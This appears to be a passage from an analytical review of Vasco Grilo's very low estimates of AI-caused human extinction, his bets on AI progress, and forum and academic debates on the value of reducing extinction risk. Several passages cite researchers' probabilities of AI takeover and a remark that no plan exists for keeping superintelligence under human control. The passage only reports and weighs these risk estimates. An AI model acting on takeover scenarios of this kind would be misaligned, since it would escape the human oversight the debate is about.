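Grilo's guess that AI would "very likely" leave suitable successors doesn't lower his estimate of extinction risk, but it lowers what he thinks is at stake. A commenter named Ariel asked whether he was rejecting the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including worthless ones. Grilo replied that he had no strong view on whether a future under unaligned AI would be as valuable as one under humans, which fits poorly with his guess about successors.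 He had also treated extinction through AI as worse than extinction through nuclear war in his nuclear post, because another intelligent species could evolve after a nuclear war but would arguably never regain control from an AI.

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, raised the opposite worry, that it is a mistake to treat literal extinction as the main test. He thinks extinction is much less likely than other ways for AI to make the future go badly. Grilo replied by wondering whether the two probabilities are proportional, in which case a low extinction risk would imply a low risk of the other bad outcomes. He gave no argument that they are, and an AI that takes power has no obvious need to kill everyone.

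Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Grilo's use of medians, expects about half of the people then alive to die if AI takes over, but gives only a 25% chance of human extinction in the 300 years after a takeover. He does not count it as extinction if people knowingly choose to die out or to become something else. On these figures, an estimate of extinction risk alone leaves out three quarters of AI takeovers.

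### AI and nuclear war, per dollar

From his February figures, Grilo calculated the extinction risk per dollar already being spent to reduce it. He put the risk from AI at 1.69 million times the risk from nuclear war (10^-5 divided by 5.93 × 10^-12). Spending on nuclear risk was 35.4 times spending on AI safety ($4.04 billion a year against $114 million), so the risk per dollar was 59.8 million times as high for AI. He based his advice that donors favour AI on this ratio, but he did not think the best grants in the two areas would differ by nearly that much, partly because work on nuclear war has indirect benefits.

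Johannes Ackva, who advises donors at the charity Founders Pledge, objected to the spending figures. The $4.04 billion came from a guess by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on nuclear risk, mostly through governments. Ackva called that range made up and said that a similar count for AI might also reach billions if it included the officials who regulate technology. Philanthropic spending on nuclear risk was only about $30 million a year. He argued that private donors can fund work that a government can't, such as challenging its own policy, so large government budgets don't show that donations would be wasted.

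Ackva's criticism led Grilo to make one correction, raising his figure for AI safety spending from $79.8 million to $114 million to include work inside AI companies. They still disagreed about whether to count government money, though Ackva was fairly convinced that the basic conclusion would stand.

Grilo's ranking of AI above nuclear war holds despite his objections. With $30 million in place of $4.04 billion, the ratio is still about 440,000. It is much more sensitive to the risk estimates. Using the June figure of 10^-8 for AI lowers the ratio from 59.8 million to about 60,000. If the nuclear risk is also as high as the median superforecaster thought, about 3.57 × 10^-6 a year, the ratio falls to about 0.1 and nuclear war becomes the better target. With his June AI estimate, the ranking therefore holds only if the nuclear risk is far below what the forecasters believed.

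### His bets, and what others think

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024) sets out the terms of Grilo's best-known wager. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for American inflation since April 2024. Colbourn thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people in all areas, was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom.

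The bet is a poor test of an estimate as low as 10^-7. Grilo calculated that it would beat investing the money if he expected to receive more than 60% of the payment. Anyone who trusted Colbourn to pay and put the chance of extinction before 2028 below 40% would have found it attractive.

His later bets are about the pace of AI and its economic effects. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, he offered $10,000, in January 2025 dollars, to anyone who would bet that a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI would resolve by the end of 2028. On 19 May 2025 he made a bet with the superforecaster David Manheim on American unemployment in 2027. Grilo loses $2,000 if the rate is above 8% and wins $1,000 if it is lower, so he needs a probability of winning above two thirds to expect a profit. Manheim was betting partly on a recession and on economic policy under Trump,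 so even a loss for Grilo would be weak evidence about AI. Grilo wrote when announcing the bet that he mostly thinks of AI as normal technology.

Greenblatt proposed a larger wager, in which Grilo would pay him $50,000 upfront and receive $75,000 if AI could not do the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. Grilo replied that he would want a higher interest rate than the 4.5% built into the offer.

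Some researchers at the leading AI companies put the risk far higher than he does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within a decade above 10%, which is at least a million times Grilo's ten-year figure. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which bears directly on the "tight control" that Grilo used to justify going below his prior. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, told Grilo that he put AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining that 35% with Greenblatt's figure for extinction after a takeover implies a chance of extinction of nearly 9%, though some of it would fall after the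 ten years.

Drawing on his work at the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for an AI to kill everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan dismisses the idea in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), where he announces that he has paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

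None of these numbers comes from an accepted method. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people who quote a "p(doom)" don't all mean extinction. This weakens both Hubinger's 10% and Grilo's 10^-7, but the uncertainty is a bigger problem for the lower number. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (January 2026) holds that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. On that assumption, Grilo's ten-year total can be right only if the chance of extinction given superintelligence is at most 1 in 100,000.

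### Waiting for the answer

Surviving will not settle the matter soon. Suppose someone is undecided between an annual risk of 10^-8 and one of 10^-3. A year without extinction multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by

(1 - 10^-8) / (1 - 10^-3) ≈ 1.001,

a shift of 0.1%. Ten safe years shift them by 1%, so a person who began at 50% would end at about 50.25%. Doubling the odds would take nearly 700 years. Even an estimate of 10% per decade loses little by a safe decade, which moves the odds against it by only 11%. Colbourn's view is more exposed. He gave about a 50% chance that doom would spare him from repaying Grilo, so survival to the end of 2027 would double the odds against him.

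The intermediate steps can be checked sooner. Grilo estimated a 0.1% chance that world output would grow 30% in a single year by 2027. If that happened, his figures would imply a 0.01% chance of extinction, a thousand times his starting estimate, and the debate would then be about whether 0.01% was far too low.

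## Why he thinks preventing extinction adds little to the value of the future

Grilo's argument in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* would apply even if the chance of extinction in the next few decades were 10%.

The probabilities of all possible futures add up to 1, so an intervention that makes early extinction less likely must make other futures more likely. The usual calculation assumes that the other futures, including the astronomically valuable ones, become more likely in proportion to how likely they already were. Grilo expects nearly all of the added probability to go to futures slightly better than early extinction, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. He thinks the more valuable a future is, the less its probability rises, so the astronomically valuable ones become hardly any more likely.

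He supports this mainly with analogies. A pen missing from a desk is far more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars, and moving a mass gets harder the further it has to go. He also points to interventions with measurable effects, like those in global health, whose benefits seem to fade within decades or centuries.

He also compares humanity's future to one person's life. One more year for humanity is worth about 8 × 10^7 lives of a hundred years each. As a share of the 1.40 × 10^52 lives he expects the future to hold, that is like 1.8 × 10^-35 seconds of the person's life. Protecting someone from death for so short a time would hardly affect their life expectancy.

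To illustrate how quickly the effect could fade, Grilo supposed that the added probability falls exponentially with the value v of the future. The extra value from futures of value v is then proportional to v × e^-v. At v = 1.40 × 10^52, that product is about 10^(-6.08 × 10^51), which is effectively zero.

### Testing the exponential

If early extinction is worth roughly nothing, the gain from an intervention is the probability it moves away from extinction multiplied by the average value of the futures it moves that probability to. When the probability added to a future of value v is proportional to e^(-v/s), that average is s. Grilo uses e^-v, so s is 1, and he measures v in lives. Removing a 1% risk of human extinction would therefore gain a hundredth of a life.

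This is far too low even by his own figures, since he values a single extra year at 8 × 10^7 lives. The formula also depends on the unit. If he had counted in trillions of lives, the same e^-v would have made the average a trillion lives. Exponential decay does not by itself make the gain small, because the gain also depends on the choice of s.

Other curves give very different answers. The last three rows here assume that the future holds between 1 and 10^54 lives.

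| How the added probability falls with value | Average value of the futures that receive it | Gain from removing a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, s = 1 life | 1 life | 0.01 lives |
| Exponentially, s = 8 × 10^7 lives | 8 × 10^7 lives | 800,000 lives |
| As v^-2 | about 124 lives | 1.2 lives |
| As v^-1.5 | 10^27 lives | 10^25 lives |
| As v^-1 (loguniform) | about 8 × 10^51 lives | about 8 × 10^49 lives |

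If the probability density is proportional to v^-1.5, half of the probability goes to futures of fewer than 4 lives and 99% to futures of fewer than 10,000. Yet the average is 10^27 lives, because the remaining 1% includes some enormous futures. So Grilo could be right that almost all the probability goes to nearby futures and still be wrong about the gain. His conclusion depends on the distribution having an extremely thin tail. When Owen Cotton-Barratt questioned this, Grilo replied that he had no strong view on the exact shape but that exponential decay is typical in many contexts.

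### What would have to happen after 2025

A forum user called tobycrisford (not Toby Ord) approached the question year by year. Let p be the risk of extinction next year and U the expected value of the future if humanity survives the year. The future is then worth (1 - p) × U, and cutting p by dp adds U × dp. If U is astronomical, the gain is too, unless dp is astronomically small.

Grilo objected that this considers only two outcomes. He imagined 101 possible futures, numbered from 0 (extinction) to 100, with future i worth 10^i - 1 lives. If removing a 1% extinction risk moves all of that probability to the next future, which is worth 9 lives, the expected gain is only 0.09 lives.

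But tobycrisford noticed that later risks would have to rise for this to happen. Suppose the extinction risk is 1% in both 2025 and 2026, and someone removes the 2025 risk. The chance of surviving both years rises from 98.01% to 99%. To bring it back down to 98.01%, the 2026 risk would have to rise to 1.99%. There is no obvious reason why preventing extinction in one year would make it more likely in the next.

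Grilo accepted that his view implies something like this, though he did not expect people to get worse at preventing extinction. He thought it was much easier to move probability from extinction in 2025 to extinction in 2026 than to move it to an astronomically valuable future.

This could be partly true, because a world that nearly goes extinct in 2025 is probably more dangerous than average and may still contain whatever caused the crisis. Saving such worlds would raise the average risk in 2026. But the gain would be small only if almost all of them died out soon afterwards. Even if only one in a billion went on to a future of 10^52 lives, removing the 1% risk would still gain 10^41 lives.

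Fin Moorhouse suggested another possibility, that the means of preventing extinction might rule out the best futures. He compared this to a castaway who waits two months for a ship instead of risking a week on a raft, and survives with lasting damage to his health. This could be true of some interventions, but it would have to be shown for each one.

In the analogies with pens and physical masses, two futures count as far apart when their total values are very different. But such futures can diverge at a single event, like an officer's decision whether to carry out a launch order. How hard it is to change that decision has no obvious connection with how many people live a billion years later.

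In tobycrisford's view, fading effects should apply to what the far future is like if humanity gets there. Even if today's actions change neither the extinction risk in a distant year nor the value of that year, given survival until then, the gain is still U × dp. Distributing bed nets may have no effect on the year 5000, but human extinction in 2025 would leave nobody alive in that year.

### Bullets, births and the end of the universe

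Cotton-Barratt imagined a new danger with a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and no other effect. It would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it would restore that loss. Anyone who denies that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value must therefore say that the risk is astronomically small, that the future is not astronomically valuable, or that the real case differs from this example.

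Grilo agreed about the example and more or less chose the last option. He said removing such a risk would be practically impossible, because the cost of eliminating a risk tends to infinity as its duration tends to zero. He also thought risks become harder to reduce when more value is at stake.

Under this argument, unlike the one about probability mass, preventing extinction could be astronomically valuable but is too difficult. Cotton-Barratt accepted the link between difficulty and value as a rough starting assumption but denied that one causes the other. For instance, deflecting an asteroid takes the same rocket whether humanity would go on to settle the galaxy or die out in a thousand years.

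Grilo then asked for an example of an intervention with measured effects on welfare that last more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt answered that people are very bad at measuring effects over such periods, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against lasting effects. He thought it more reasonable to doubt whether humanity ever had a chance of an astronomically large future.

The life-expectancy analogy also drew objections. As tobycrisford pointed out, a round of Russian roulette with a probability p of death reduces your remaining life expectancy by a fraction p, however quickly it is over. Surviving 10^-35 seconds adds almost nothing to life expectancy only because there is almost no risk of dying in that time. Cotton-Barratt noted that birth takes about 0.0001% of a life, but medical care during birth can extend life by a far larger percentage. Grilo replied that the ratio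 for humanity's future is much more extreme.

A commenter called Larks gave the example of stopping a bullet, which protects someone for a thousandth of a second and gives them another 50 years. Grilo answered that a person with a bullet 25 cm from their head has a very short life expectancy, and that if humanity were in the same position, its future would not be astronomically valuable. But the value of stopping the bullet depends on how long the person lives afterwards.

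Another commenter, Dan_Keys, imagined many civilisations about as advanced as ours. If some narrowly escape extinction and go on to have astronomical value, some of those that die out would have done the same had they survived. Grilo thought such civilisations were vanishingly rare. That is hard to reconcile with his loguniform distribution, which gives futures within a factor of ten of the maximum about a 3% chance.

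Grilo did not change his view after his exchange with tobycrisford. The future could be astronomically valuable without any intervention being astronomically cost-effective if every intervention reduced extinction risk by an astronomically small amount. Grilo's only evidence that interventions have such small effects on the risk was the general pattern of effects fading.

He makes a similar demand of people who prefer to talk about existential risk. He says they can't just define existential risk reduction as permanently improving the future, and must still show that particular interventions do so. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) describes a shift in attention from AI takeover towards extreme concentrations of power among humans, and the case for working on this newer priority also depends on how long the harm would last.

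### If the danger never ends

There is another way to reach Grilo's conclusion, and it does not need his claim about nearby futures. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a simple model developed by Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

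v × [(1 - r) + (1 - r)^2 + (1 - r)^3 + ...] = v(1 - r)/r.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises from 1 - r to 1 - r + fr. The value of the future then rises from v(1 - r)/r to v(1 - r + fr)/r, a gain of fv.

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it for this century raises the value of the future from 4 to 4.5 centuries. If it is 2%, the value rises from 49 to 49.5. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity probably won't last long anyway. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century of value.

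That can still be excellent value. Take a century of 11 billion lives, a risk of 1 in 6 per century and the median funding bar that Grilo collected, which is 2.17 × 10^-13 of risk removed per dollar. The gain is

2.17 × 10^-13 × 1.1 × 10^10 × 6 ≈ 0.014 lives per dollar,

or about $70 a life. This counts a life that would not otherwise have existed the same as a life saved. It is nowhere near astronomical, but it is much cheaper than the few thousand dollars at which charity evaluators are impressed.

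To get an astronomical result, Thorstad argues, someone who believes the risk is high now needs a "time of perils", in which the danger lasts for a short period and then falls to a very low level. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is q per century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains approximately

f × r × (1 - r)^(N-1) × v/q.

If the current risk is 20%, is cut by 10%, and drops to 0.1% once the dangerous period ends, the gain is 16 centuries of value when that period lasts two centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its table and formula give 16.) The gain falls to 2.8 centuries if the period lasts ten centuries, and to only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. It becomes huge only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny.

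Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who hope that humanity will become wiser rarely explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Economists can model richer societies spending more on safety, but Thorstad replies that these models tie risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks come from new technology. Grilo does not believe in a time of perils either, since he thinks the yearly risk of extinction has generally been falling.

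Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by controlling other risks. Larks objected to this in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, because AI seemed to be the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, defended the omission, adding that an AI that permanently halved a risk of 20% a century would only raise the value of the future from 4 centuries to 9. A third, Wei Dai, asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever. He argued that a mature civilisation would face few technological surprises and could build defences against every known danger. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some threat exists that it could not defend against.

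Wei Dai's question is a serious problem for the constant-risk model, since a time of perils doesn't have to be likely. Suppose someone gives only a 1% chance to a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 10^-8 a century. The 10% cut is then worth at least

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10^8 = 16,000 centuries.

Rapid growth can have a similar effect even if risk does not fall. The growth models in the main part of Thorstad's paper let the value of a century rise no faster than the square of the number of centuries. If humans spread into space and the twentieth century from now held a billion times as many lives as this one, a constant 20% risk per century would leave a 1.2% chance of surviving until then. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 290,000 times the value of the present century. So the model refutes the claim that reducing risk is astronomically valuable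 only for people who are confident that the risk will persist and that growth will be fairly slow.

### Would other disasters be as bad?

Grilo also argued that even if reducing extinction risk were astronomically cost-effective, it might not be astronomically better than work on global health or animal welfare, because that work could have astronomical effects too. Alexandrie and Eden support this with models of population growth in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), a later version of which was published as a book chapter in 2025.

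They compare disasters by what they call the long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a war kills half of humanity and the population later recovers, the ratio is well below 1. If the population stays at half of what it would have been, the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. (Alexandrie's short forum summary accidentally reverses this and gives recovery the higher ratio.)

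In economic models, the population does not always recover from a catastrophe. How many children people have depends partly on wages and wealth, which depend on the amount of capital per worker. If a war kills half the people and destroys half the factories, farms and other capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Families would then have as many children as they would have had without the war, so the population would forever be half as large as it would otherwise have been. If people die but capital survives, the population clearly recovers only in the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit its size.

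To turn the ratio into advice, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. One objection on the forum was that real spending can't be divided this way, because a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness reduces the risk of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together.

The larger difficulty is that the astronomical estimates come from counting stars and the energy they supply. A war that halved the population in 2050 would not obviously halve the number of digital people living around distant stars a billion years later. That future looks more like the Malthusian model, in which resources limit the population and it recovers after a loss. The models in which it doesn't recover also don't help Grilo's main argument, because they give ordinary disasters the permanent effects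 that he thinks interventions lack.

### What donors and governments should do

Grilo would rather judge work on extinction risk by standard cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares its measurable benefits with those of other causes. His low risk estimates then become decisive. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10^-7, eliminating it would save an average of 800 of the 8 billion people alive today. At $5,000 a life, that would be worth $4 million, compared with $400 billion if the chance were 1%.

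Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but conclude that governments should spend far more. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, whether or not anyone survives. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk at about 1.85% per decade. They propose a package of American measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and expect it to lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

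Such a reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, without counting foreigners or distant generations. The package would pass if it lowered the risk by at least 0.062 points. However, the 0.1-point estimate is a judgement, and someone who thinks the risk from AI is tiny could reasonably reject it.

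For nuclear war, Grilo is closer to these figures than his disagreement with Ord suggests. He puts the chance of a nuclear war that causes a global food shortage at 0.0553% a year, or about 0.55% a decade. Ord's estimate for a full-scale nuclear war comes to about 0.51% a decade. The food shortage might not kill 5 billion people, but this kind of cost-benefit analysis doesn't require it to kill everyone.

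Shulman and Thornley do not deny that the future could be astronomically valuable. They argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on that value, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They also think such a policy would achieve little extra, since the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass a cost-benefit test.

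Refuges are an exception. These shelters could let a small group survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, but they would save few of the people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend on them only what citizens are willing to contribute for the sake of future generations. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. A private donor doesn't need to persuade voters, but would have little reason to pay for a refuge if Grilo is right that the survivors would probably add little to the value of the future.
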